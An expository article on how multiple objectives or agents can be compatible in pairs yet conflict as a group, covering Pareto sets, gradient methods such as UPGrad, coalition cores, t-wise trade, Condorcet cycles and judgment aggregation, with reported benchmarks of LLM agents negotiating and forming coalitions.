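Quinton and Rey's own method, UPGrad, handles all the gradients together. For each gradient, it finds the closest step that, to a first approximation, makes no objective worse, and then it averages these steps. With two objectives, this gives the same direction as PCGrad. With three gradients 120 degrees apart, every move makes at least one objective worse, so UPGrad stops. A long gradient still has more influence than a short one, but an objective that is already satisfied no longer stops progress on the others. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad converges to the Pareto front when the losses are smooth and convex, provided that its weights stay bounded.

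They tested the methods on image classification, using 32 images in each training step and treating the loss on each image as a separate objective. The percentages are the share of new images that the trained networks classified correctly.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Satellite images (EuroSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 69.6 | 47.7 | 68.5 |
| MGDA | 41.7 | 32.9 | 62.5 |
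| PCGrad | 49.1 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| UPGrad | 69.7 | 48.1 | 73.0 |

MGDA did badly because some images soon had tiny gradients. UPGrad clearly beat the plain average on the satellite images but barely beat it on the other two datasets. The training sets had only 1,024 images each, and Quinton and Rey describe the conflict between objectives as moderate, so these results don't show how UPGrad would do with many strongly opposed objectives.

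Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, report that most work on language models combines the rewards into a single score before computing any gradient, because separate gradients take a lot of computation. They also found that some objectives got worse during training, even under MGDA, although the gradients of each pair of objectives rarely conflicted.

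### What pairs reveal about the Pareto set

Methods like these lead to one point at a time, but we can also ask for all the Pareto optimal outcomes. It would be convenient to work them out for each pair of objectives and combine the results. The three villages at the corners of a triangle show what this would miss. Let each village's loss now be its squared distance from the shared bus stop. (Squaring changes no village's ranking of the sites, so it doesn't affect which are Pareto optimal.)

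For two villages, the Pareto optimal sites are the points on the straight line between them, so the three pairs give the three sides of the triangle. For all three villages, the Pareto optimal sites are the whole triangle, including the inside. *On the hierarchical structure of Pareto critical sets* (Gebken, Peitz and Dellnitz, 2018) uses a triangle like this as its opening example.

This follows from the hull test. Each village's gradient points from the stop towards the village. Some weighted average of these gradients is zero exactly when the stop is a weighted average of the villages' positions, that is, when it lies in the triangle. If the triangle is equilateral, the gradients at the centre are 120 degrees apart. Moving the stop from the centre towards the midpoint of any two villages brings it closer to both, so the centre is not Pareto optimal for any pair.

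Combining the results for pairs would therefore leave out the centre, which is the fairest site. If the sides are 4 km long, the centre is 2.31 km from each village, while every point on the sides is at least 3.46 km from one of them.

Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019), in *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, prove a general version. A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount, as the squared distance does. Given m such losses f₁ to f_m, all at least twice continuously differentiable, and weights w₁ to w_m that are not negative and add up to 1, let

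x*(w) = the point that minimizes w₁f₁(x) + … + w_m f_m(x)

As the weights vary, x*(w) covers the whole Pareto set, whereas in the housemates example no weighted sum could select Lukewarm all day. If the m gradients also span m − 1 dimensions at every Pareto optimal point, then different weights give different points, and the Pareto set is a simplex, possibly with curved sides. It is a segment for two objectives, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner is the best point for one objective, and the face joining any group of corners is the Pareto set for the corresponding objectives.

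The pairs give only the edges of this shape. For four objectives, these are the six edges of a tetrahedron, without its faces or interior.

The condition on the gradients is necessary. Hamada and colleagues give an example with three objectives in which the gradients of the second and third are exactly opposed at the best point for the first. One corner of the triangle then touches the opposite side, and the Pareto set becomes two regions joined at a single point. Tilting the first loss slightly restores the triangle. They prove that almost any small change of this kind works if the number of dimensions is at least m and greater than 2m − 4.

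Small groups of objectives reveal more when there are many objectives and few dimensions. Gebken and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, every Pareto stationary point for the whole group is already stationary for some subgroup of at most d + 1 objectives. Suppose the objectives are to be close to each of four villages at the corners of a square. The Pareto set is the whole square, and two triples are enough to cover it, each giving the triangle on one side of a diagonal. The pairs give only the four sides and the two diagonals. In a plane, pairs are enough to find the boundary of the Pareto set and triples cover the interior, at least for smooth problems that meet some technical conditions. However, we don't know beforehand which triples are needed, so in general we may have to check them all.

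### When almost everything is Pareto optimal

The Pareto set tends to grow as objectives are added, because an outcome dominates another only if it is at least as good on every objective. If two outcomes have random, unrelated scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two objectives and about 0.2% with ten.

To see how many of N random outcomes are undominated, line them up from best to worst on the first objective. Only the outcomes ahead of the k-th one can dominate it. It is undominated if none of them also beats it on all the other m − 1 objectives. If U(N, m) is the expected number of undominated outcomes, then

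U(N, m) = the sum, for k from 1 to N, of U(k, m − 1)/k

With one objective, only the best outcome is undominated, so U(k, 1) = 1. With two, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is roughly ln N. Repeating the step gives an approximation that Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, cite from earlier work:

U(N, m) ≈ (ln N)^(m − 1) / (m − 1)!

This holds when m is fixed and N is very large, and it can be badly wrong otherwise. Here are the figures for 1,000 outcomes:

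| Objectives | Expected number undominated | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 157 | 95 |
| 10 | 765 | 99 |
| 20 | more than 999 | 0.07 |

Ilienko and Jin prove that almost none of N outcomes are dominated once the number of objectives, m, rises well past 2.885 × ln N. That threshold is about 20 objectives for a thousand outcomes and only about 40 for a million. It comes from counting the pairs in which one outcome dominates the other. There are about N² ordered pairs, and the first outcome dominates the second with probability 1/2^m, so the expected number of such pairs falls to about 1 when 2^m reaches N².

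With 20 unrelated objectives, knowing that an outcome is Pareto optimal tells us almost nothing. Real objectives are rarely unrelated, however. If they tend to favour the same outcomes, fewer outcomes are Pareto optimal. But every outcome is Pareto optimal if two objectives are exactly opposed, even if there are no other objectives.

The compatibility cost is still informative in such cases. Suppose that each of 1,000 outcomes has a random loss between 0 and 1 on each of ten objectives. The compatibility cost of a typical pair of objectives is then about 0.03, and the chance that any of the 45 pairs has a cost above 0.1 is below 0.2%. The cost for all ten together is typically about 0.5. Objectives can therefore look almost perfectly compatible in pairs while the best outcome for the whole group is mediocre, even if nobody designed them to clash.

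### Conflict between sets of objectives

One way to cope with a crowded Pareto front is to drop objectives that make little difference to it. Comparing objectives only in pairs can lead to dropping the wrong ones. Starting in 2006, Dimo Brockhoff and Eckart Zitzler developed a measure of conflict between sets of objectives. Under a given set, solution x is at least as good as solution y only if it is at least as good on every objective in the set. Two sets conflict if any such comparison has a different result under one than under the other.

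Suppose Ana and Ben's landlord wants to minimize the sum of their losses. Whenever one programme is at least as good as another for both Ana and Ben, it is at least as good for the landlord too. The set {Ana, Ben} therefore doesn't conflict with the set {Ana, Ben, landlord}, and we can drop the landlord's objective without changing the Pareto front. Comparing objectives in pairs doesn't reveal this, because the landlord disagrees with Ana about Morning and Evening, and with Ben about Midday and Evening.

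Brockhoff and Zitzler also measure the error from dropping an objective that is not redundant. This error, δ, is the most by which x can be worse than y on a dropped objective when x is at least as good on all the others. If we drop Cleo from the original three housemates, Midday appears to dominate Morning, although it is 0.8 worse for her. That is the largest such error, so δ is 0.8. Dropping Ana or Ben instead gives a δ of 0.9, so none of the three is close to redundant. With many objectives, one can look for the smallest set that keeps δ below a chosen limit, or for the set of a given size with the smallest δ. Both searches are hard in the worst case, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added objective.

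An objective that is redundant in this sense can still prevent agreement. At a tolerance of 0.3, Ana and Ben both accept Midday, where their losses add up to 0.3. If the landlord insists on a total loss of at most 0.2, no programme suits all three, even though the landlord's objective has no effect on the Pareto front.

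## Deals between pairs and deals for the whole group

In every example so far, adding a member to a group has made agreement harder or made no difference. In trade, a new member can make agreement easier, because each one brings something to exchange. Three people can sometimes all gain from a deal even when no two of them could both gain by trading only with each other.

*Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities* (Goldman and Starr, 1982) gives a small example, which we can set in the housemates' kitchen. Each housemate owns one box of each of two foods.

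| Housemate | Owns | Value of a box of apples | Value of a box of bread | Value of a box of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | apples, bread | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | bread, cheese | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | cheese, apples | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ana wants Cleo's apples, but Cleo has no use for Ana's bread. Ben wants Ana's bread, but Ana has no use for his cheese. Cleo wants Ben's cheese, but Ben has no use for her apples. So no two of them can make a trade that helps one without hurting the other.

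All three can gain by trading together. Ana gives her bread to Ben, Ben gives his cheese to Cleo, and Cleo gives her apples to Ana. Each gives up a box they value at 1 and gets one they value at 2, so each person's total rises from 3 to 4.

This is consistent with the rule that a group's compatibility cost is at least that of its highest-cost pair. Under that rule, a pair can choose any outcome, including one in which a third person gives something away. Ana and Ben would both be happy with the three-way swap, but they cannot carry it out without Cleo.

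The example does not depend on the zeros in the table of values. If everyone's least favourite food were worth 0.4 a box, Ana would give at most two boxes of bread for one of apples and Cleo would want at least two and a half, so they still could not agree on a trade. The problem is that each housemate owns none of one food.

The housemates could also reach the same result through two-person swaps if one of them were willing to be worse off at first. Ana could swap her bread for Ben's cheese, which she doesn't want, and then swap the cheese for Cleo's apples. Her total would fall from 3 to 2 and then rise to 4. But she would have to know beforehand that Cleo would take the cheese.

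Goldman and Starr call an allocation t-wise optimal if no group of t traders can make at least one of them better off and none worse off by rearranging what they own. Pairwise optimality is the case t = 2. If t is the total number of traders, t-wise optimality is Pareto optimality. The housemates' starting position is pairwise optimal but not Pareto optimal.

### When trading in pairs is enough

Two older theorems give conditions under which pairwise optimality implies Pareto optimality. These conditions depend on who owns what, which is easier to observe than what people want.

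Allan Feldman's condition is that everyone owns some of the same good, and that people value it. Suppose each housemate also has two coins, and everyone values a coin at 1. Ana can buy Cleo's apples for 1.5 coins, because they are worth 2 to Ana and only 1 to Cleo. Cleo can then buy Ben's cheese for the same price, and Ben can buy Ana's bread. Both sides gain from every deal, and everyone ends up with two boxes of their favourite food and the two coins they started with.

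The coins work because they give every food a common price. If no pair can gain from another trade and everyone still has some coins, then everyone who owns apples must value them at the same number of coins, or one owner would buy from another. That number is the price. Anyone without apples must value them at the price or less, or they would buy some. The same is true of every other food.

Now consider any rearrangement among the whole group. People give up only what they own, which they value at exactly its price, and nothing they receive is worth more to them than its price. So, measured in coins,

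each person's gain ≤ price of what they receive − price of what they give up

Whatever one person gives up, another receives, so the right-hand sides add up to zero. Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. (Diminishing returns only strengthen this, because they make a large rearrangement less attractive than a small one.)

Trout Rader's condition is that one trader owns some of every good. Suppose a shopkeeper has a box of each food and values all three equally. The shopkeeper swaps apples for Ana's bread, bread for Ben's cheese and cheese for Cleo's apples. Each housemate gains 1, and the shopkeeper still has one box of each food. The shopkeeper's rates of exchange serve as the prices. If no pair can gain by trading, everyone else's rates must fit the shopkeeper's, because anyone whose rates didn't fit could still make a deal with the shopkeeper.

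The shopkeeper has a definite rate of exchange between every two foods. In the shared-computer example, by contrast, C didn't mind how A and B divided the rest of the time, so C's agreement with each of them guaranteed nothing about the two of them together. The shopkeeper example also sets a weaker requirement, because common prices prove only that no mutual gains remain, and somebody may still have a high loss.

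### Trades that need a larger group

Goldman and Starr extend both conditions to larger groups. If some trader owns some of every good except at most t − 2, t-wise optimality implies Pareto optimality. The same is true if all but at most t − 2 traders own some of one particular good. When t = 2, these are Rader's and Feldman's conditions.

Suppose a market has a hundred traders like Ana, a hundred like Ben and a hundred like Cleo. Each of them lacks only one food, so if no three of the 300 can gain from a trade, no larger group can either. Whatever the traders own, groups larger than the number of goods never need checking. As with Helly's theorem, this limit stays the same when more people are added.

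But no fixed group size is enough for every market. With a fourth housemate, Dan, and a fourth food, dates, suppose Ana owns apples and bread, Ben owns bread and cheese, Cleo owns cheese and dates, and Dan owns dates and apples. Each person values the first food listed for them at 2, the second at 1 and the others at 0. Only a swap among all four helps anyone, because each person's favourite food has just one other owner. In a longer ring of the same kind, the swap would need all the members.

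Goldman and Starr prove that if t-wise optimality does not guarantee Pareto optimality for some pattern of ownership, it does not guarantee (t + 1)-wise optimality either. This means there are preferences for which no t traders can gain but some t + 1 can, though these need not be the traders' actual preferences. In the ring of four, for example, no two or three people can gain. But if Ana liked dates as much as apples, she could give her bread to Ben, who would give his cheese to Cleo, who would give her dates to Ana. These three could then make a deal without Dan, but still no two of the four could.

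Even if a profitable ring exists, the traders may not use it. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) models an economy in which individuals propose their own prices and trades. If the economy contains a ring with gains from trade, the ring's members trade in at least one equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody trades, because a person cannot trade if nobody else proposes a trade.

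### When some members would do better by leaving

A deal can benefit everyone and still fall apart if some of its members could do better without the rest. Suppose three people can share a prize worth 1, but any two of them can take the whole prize and leave the third with nothing. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be their shares. No pair has a reason to leave only if

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to add up to at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. If the three split it equally, any two can leave and take half each. If two people have half each, the third can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4. Whoever is left out can then make a similar offer, and this can continue without end.

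Any two of the three demands are compatible, because giving the whole prize to the person who appears in both satisfies them. The three cannot all be satisfied together, so they form a minimal conflict set.

In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. If v(S) is what a group S can get on its own, and N is the group of everybody, a division is in the core when it shares out exactly v(N) and gives every group S at least v(S) in total. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) uses this definition and notes that the core may be empty, as it is for the prize.

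In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found an exact test for whether the core is non-empty. Suppose people divide their time among different groups, so that each person's time adds up to 1 and all members of a group spend the same share of their time in it. A game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than v(N). The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) states the theorem that the core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced.

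One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a division gives every group at least v(S). If we multiply each group's total by its share of the time and add up the results, each person's payment counts exactly once, so the sum is v(N). The timetable therefore can't produce more than v(N). With the prize, the three pairs can each operate half the time and produce 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so no division gives every pair at least what it could get on its own.

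*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has an example with a non-empty core. Three agents can earn 10, 10 and 4 alone. The first two can earn 26 together, either of them can earn 16 with the third, and all three can earn 36. If each pair worked together half the time, the total would be 29. The best timetable without the full group pairs the first two all the time and leaves the third alone, for a total of 30. Both totals are below 36, and if the three agents divide the 36 into 14, 14 and 8, no agent or pair could earn more by leaving.

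Sometimes a group that breaks away can impose a decision on everyone else. Suppose any two of the three villages on the ring road can decide where their shared bus stop goes. If it is in one village, the other two would prefer it halfway between them. If it is between two villages, the nearer one and the third village would both prefer it just past the nearer one, on the third village's side. No site is stable, and majority voting can move from option to option without settling in the same way.

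On roads with no loops, a stable site always exists. This is a special case of a theorem in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games* (Demange, 2024), which holds for any number of villages and any rule about which groups can impose a decision, as long as two groups with no members in common can never both do so. The proof uses a version of Helly's theorem. On roads without loops, if every two stretches in a set of connected stretches overlap, then all of them share a point. This can fail for arcs of a ring road.

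### When stable groups always form

People often cannot bargain over the gains before they join a group. A worker joining a firm may know the pay and the colleagues in advance but have no say in either. Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, asked when such choices lead to a stable division of people into coalitions. A division is stable if no set of people would all prefer forming a coalition together to staying in their current ones.

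Pycia's answer depends on whether preferences are "pairwise aligned", meaning that any two people rank the coalitions that contain them both in the same order, except the coalition of everybody. For example, if a firm would rather employ one worker alone than together with a second, the first worker must also prefer to be the only employee.

Pairwise alignment is much stronger than pairwise compatibility, because it requires two people to agree on every comparison between coalitions that include them both. They can still disagree completely about coalitions that include only one of them.

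The theorem covers a range of circumstances, such as different levels of productivity, that lead to different preferences. If the range is varied enough, stable coalitions exist in all circumstances exactly when preferences are pairwise aligned in all of them. "Varied enough" means, roughly, that a change in circumstances can move any coalition up or down its members' rankings. Large enough coalitions must also be possible, as they are when every firm can employ at least two workers.

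An example from an earlier version, Pycia (2010), has two firms, f and g, and two workers. Each coalition produces an output and divides it among its members. If every coalition divides its output equally, stable coalitions always exist. The coalition with the highest output per head is the first choice of all its members, so they form it. The same argument then applies to whoever is left.

Now suppose each member's share is proportional to the utility they would get from the coalition's whole output. (Pycia calls this Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining.) In one set of circumstances, the coalitions that matter pay the following:

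| Coalition | Firm f | Firm g | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and worker 1 | 13.1 | – | 13.9 | – |
| f and worker 2 | 13.9 | – | – | 11.1 |
| g and both workers | – | 18.6 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

No arrangement is stable. If both workers are at g, worker 1 and firm f would rather pair up. Firm f would then rather have worker 2, who would gladly take the job. But once worker 2 is at f, both workers would rather be at g.

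Surprisingly, preferences in these circumstances are pairwise aligned. They stop being aligned if productivity changes so that f gets 14.2 from employing both workers and 13.1 from employing only worker 1, while worker 1 gets 13.4 when both are employed and 13.9 when employed alone. The two then disagree about whether to include the other worker, yet a stable arrangement exists. So checking alignment in one situation doesn't settle whether stable coalitions exist there. They are guaranteed only when preferences are aligned across the whole range of situations.

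The reason is that a change in circumstances can expose a hidden cycle. Suppose A prefers B to C as a partner, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. Suppose also that all three can form a coalition, ABC, that some fourth person is not in it, and that in some circumstances A ranks ABC between AB and AC while the preferences among pairs stay the same. If preferences are aligned, then:

1. A prefers AB to ABC, so B does too.
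2. B prefers BC to AB, and therefore to ABC, so C also prefers BC to ABC.
3. C prefers AC to BC, and therefore to ABC, so A also prefers AC to ABC.

But A ranks ABC above AC, which is a contradiction, so alignment in all circumstances rules out such cycles. This argument depends on the coalition of three being possible. If people can only form pairs, as when they choose roommates, any two of them have only one possible coalition in common, so they are aligned automatically and the cycle can still occur.

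Researchers have started to test whether AI agents form stable groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested *Coalition-of-Thought*, a prompting method that guides an agent through choosing a group, in 2,400 episodes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that 73.2% of groupings of 4, 8 or 16 agents were stable when the agents used a version of this method, compared with 58.4% when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A grouping counts as stable here if no single agent would rather move on its own, even if two agents could both gain by leaving together to form a new group.

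### Negotiations between AI agents

In other experiments, language models negotiate on behalf of different parties. The researchers usually made sure that some outcome was acceptable to everyone, or at least to everyone who wanted a deal. The agreement rates therefore measure how often the agents find such an outcome, not how often their goals conflict.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2024 experiment in which six parties negotiate about a building project. Of 720 possible deals, 55 satisfy at least five parties, including the two that hold a veto, and 12 satisfy all six. In 20 games, GPT-4o ended with a deal for at least five parties 75% of the time and a deal for all six 10% of the time. The figures were 90% and 65% for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model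 DeepSeek-R1, and 63% and 47% for a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the deal until it meets that party's minimum. GPT-4o therefore satisfied at least five parties more often than the program did, but satisfied all six much less often.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation game in which five parties settle five issues and a deal needs four votes. One party secretly wants no deal. At least one possible deal always meets the minimums of the other four, but two of them have instructions to hold out for more. Each model played all five parties in 200 games.

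| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 99.5% | 67.8% |

A high agreement rate can therefore mean that agents are giving away too much. In the first two models, by contrast, hard bargainers voted against 81% and 72%, respectively, of the proposals that already met their minimum, and one such vote plus the saboteur's was enough to block a deal. Agents that kept a record of whom to trust usually identified the saboteur within a few games. Keeping this record raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the instructions explained how to use it.

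Keeping track of the negotiation may matter even more. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents bargained over a regulation for 15 turns, after which an authority would decide whatever remained open. Without structured notes, the agents failed to reach agreement in 314 of 315 runs. When they wrote their own short notes on concessions and open issues, they reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs with Gemini 3.1, 41 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 32 with GPT-4.1. Giving them the same notes ready-made had no effect.

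Much larger groups can fail even when the conflict is mild. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 agents in a network had to agree on one of two colours, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. An agent would get £0.20 if all agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if they agreed on the other and nothing without unanimity, so agreeing on either colour would lose it at most a quarter of its maximum payoff. Six older open models reached consensus in 7.6% of games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 71% under a somewhat different mix of conditions. When the network consisted of tight clusters and the agents could not send messages, even ChatGPT never reached consensus.

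Agents can also fail to agree when their goals do not conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen3 models to agree on a number, and no model had a reason to prefer one number over another. The groups agreed in 46.6% of runs with four agents and 33.3% with 16. So a failed negotiation between AI agents does not prove that their goals were incompatible.

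The voting rule affects which deals pass. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes games in which three copies of a model each represent a different group, and one copy chooses the only plan that goes to a vote. GPT-4.1 played two versions of each of 12 games, and every game had one plan that would benefit all three groups. When two votes were enough, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than it would have been with no deal. When a deal needed all three votes, only two passed, and both benefited every group.

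Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. One of them had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The second group's representative voted no, so everyone got the payoffs for no deal. The proposer could have secured 57 with the other compromise. Only six of the 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, which is about how many such plans a proposer choosing at random would have offered. The voters approved every offer that benefited all three groups, so their votes did not prevent these deals. In all 60 games, the representative whose group stood to lose had asked for a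 plan that benefited all three groups before the proposer made an offer.

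## Majorities that are consistent in pairs and inconsistent overall

Ana, Ben and Cleo could settle the thermostat by voting. Leaving out the two lukewarm programmes for now, their losses give these rankings:

| Housemate | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Midday | Morning | Evening |
| Ben | Evening | Midday | Morning |
| Cleo | Morning | Evening | Midday |

Ana and Ben prefer Midday to Morning, Ana and Cleo prefer Morning to Evening, and Ben and Cleo prefer Evening to Midday. Every programme therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each housemate does. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

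If they vote on two programmes at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three win. If Morning faces Evening first, Morning wins and then loses to Midday. If Midday faces Evening first, Evening wins and then loses to Morning.

Lukewarm all day would not help, because it loses to each of the three by two votes to one, even though it has the lowest compatibility cost of all the programmes. Majority voting counts how many people prefer one option to another, not how much each would lose.

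### Two majorities overlap, but three may not

We can treat each majority's preference as a demand on the group's ranking, such as "Midday above Morning". A single ranking can satisfy any two of the three demands, but not all three, so the three demands form a minimal conflict set.

Any two majorities share a member because each contains more than half of the voters. Ana belongs to the majorities for Midday over Morning and for Morning over Evening, so her ranking satisfies both. But no voter belongs to all three majorities.

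In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published a general test for whether a voting rule can produce a cycle. A group of voters is "winning" if it gets its way whenever all its members prefer one option to another. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning groups such that no voter belongs to all of them. The rule can produce a cycle if and only if there are at least that many options.

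The reason is that a cycle of k options has k steps, each supported by a winning group. If k is below the Nakamura number, somebody belongs to all k groups, and that person's own preferences would have to form a cycle, which a ranking cannot do. Conversely, suppose k winning groups have no common member, and arrange k options in a circle with one group assigned to each step. Every voter is missing from at least one group, so we can give that voter a ranking that breaks the circle at that group's step and agrees with all the others. Every step then has the support of its whole group, so the k options form a cycle.

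With three or more voters, majority rule has a Nakamura number of three, so it can produce a cycle among three options but not between two. The only exception is four voters, where the number is four. A majority then needs three people and leaves out at most one, so it takes four majorities for every voter to be left out of at least one. Four voters can therefore handle three options without a cycle.

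If a decision needs q votes out of n, a winning group leaves out at most n − q voters, and the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. For 100 voters, this gives:

| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Options the rule can handle without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | infinite | any number |

A high threshold avoids cycles by leaving more pairs of options undecided. If the housemates require unanimity, none of their three programmes beats another, so they still have no way to choose.

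A budget can be divided in infinitely many ways, so any threshold short of unanimity allows cycles for some preferences. But a high enough threshold can guarantee an option that no other option beats. Suppose that voters must choose d numbers, that every point is available, and that each voter prefers whichever point is closest to their ideal. If a change needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes, each winning group leaves out less than 1/(d + 1) of the voters, so any d + 1 winning groups share a voter.

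For each winning group, take the smallest convex set that contains its members' ideal points. Any d + 1 winning groups share a voter, so their sets share that voter's ideal point. By Helly's theorem, some point c lies in all the sets. If a winning group preferred another point y to c, all its members' ideal points would be closer to y than to c, and so would every point in its convex set. That is impossible, because c is in the set and cannot be closer to y than to itself. So no winning group can replace c. Choosing one number therefore requires only a simple majority, while choosing two requires more than two thirds of the votes and choosing ten requires more than 91%.

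### Voting on linked questions

Majorities can also contradict themselves on yes-or-no questions. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives a well-known example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is legally liable exactly when there was a binding contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
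|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: Was there a binding contract? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| q: Did the defendant break it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| p and q: Is the defendant liable? | Yes | No | No | No |

A majority thinks there was a contract, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks the defendant is not liable. Any two of these positions are consistent, but all three are not. The housemates' cycle is the same kind of problem, where the questions are ones such as "Is Midday better than Morning?" and the answers must form a ranking.

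Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found that, with an odd number of voters (at least three), majority voting on linked propositions is always consistent if and only if every inconsistent set of positions contains an inconsistent subset of at most two positions. This condition is called the median property.

The proof that the median property is enough uses the same overlap as before. If more than half of the voters hold one position and more than half hold another, at least one voter holds both. That voter's positions are consistent, so these two are consistent with each other. The majority's positions therefore contain no inconsistent pair, and by the median property they are all consistent together.

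Without the property, some minimal conflict set has at least three positions. If three voters each reject a different position in that set and accept the rest, each voter is consistent, because dropping any one position from a minimal conflict set removes the conflict. But at least two of the three voters accept each position, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set.

Majority rule is therefore guaranteed to produce consistent results exactly when every conflict comes down to two positions, which is also when checking pairs finds every conflict. If a conflict needs three or more positions, checking pairs can miss it and majorities can produce it. Endriss adds that computing whether a long list of questions has the median property is very hard in the worst case.

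A higher threshold prevents inconsistency here too. If no minimal conflict set has more than k positions, the positions held by more than (k − 1)/k of the voters are consistent, because any k of them share a voter. For the judges, k is 3, so the court could accept a position only if all three held it, and it would not decide any of its questions.

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, studied what a group could reasonably do when its majorities conflict. They consider every consistent set of answers that agrees with the majority on as many questions as possible, meaning that no other consistent set agrees on all the same questions and more. These are exactly the results a group can reach by voting on one question at a time and skipping any that earlier answers have settled. For the court there are three, and each is one judge's view. Voting on contract and breach first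 gives Judge 1's view, while voting on contract and liability first gives Judge 2's.

When a group ranks options, a slight inconsistency can be enough for the order of voting to change the answer to every question. Nehring and colleagues found that the problem is much less severe when groups choose committees or allocate resources.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule is only one way to turn individual rankings into a group ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no method can satisfy all the conditions in this table.

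| Condition | A method that satisfies all the others |
|---|---|
| The method works for any combination of individual rankings | Majority votes, if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd |
| The result is a ranking, without cycles | Majority votes on each pair of options |
| If everybody prefers x to y, so does the group | Always using alphabetical order |
| The group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y | The Borda count |
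| No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail | Copying one voter's ranking |

The five conditions therefore form a minimal conflict set.

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The housemates' three programmes get three points each, so they tie. But if Evening becomes unavailable, Midday beats Morning by two points to one, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This breaks the fourth condition, but many people would consider that a minor flaw in a method that avoids both cycles and dictators.

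Endriss explains a similar result for linked questions that lack the median property. If a method treats all the propositions alike, decides each one only by the votes on it, and never rejects a proposition because it gained support, it can be complete and consistent only by being a dictatorship.

### Opinions on a line

When the housemates chose a constant temperature, each person's acceptable temperatures formed an interval because their preferences were single-peaked. Such preferences also help keep majorities consistent when the intervals don't overlap, as long as everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

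If the voters are lined up from left to right by their favourite options, the middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because the middle voter and everyone further right prefer it. By the same argument, it beats any option to its right. If the number of voters is odd, cycles are impossible, because this argument applies to any three options taken on their own, so one of them must beat the other two.

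Nehring and colleagues give the example of an inheritance tax. Suppose 20% of people want no tax, 35% want a rate of 10% and 45% want 50%. The middle voter wants 10%, so that rate wins. This also follows from the median property. Answers to "Should the rate be at least 10%?" and "Should it be at least 50%?" conflict only if somebody says no to the first and yes to the second, and any inconsistent set of answers to questions like these contains such a pair.

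The winner may still be unacceptable to many voters. In this example, 45% of voters get a rate 40 percentage points lower than they wanted. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a stable majority choice, but they do not guarantee that everyone's goals can be satisfied together.

The assumption is reasonable for a tax rate or a temperature, but it is a strong one for questions with several sides. When it holds for three options on a line, nobody likes the middle one least. In the housemates' cycle, each of the three programmes is somebody's least favourite, so the assumption fails whichever programme is placed in the middle.

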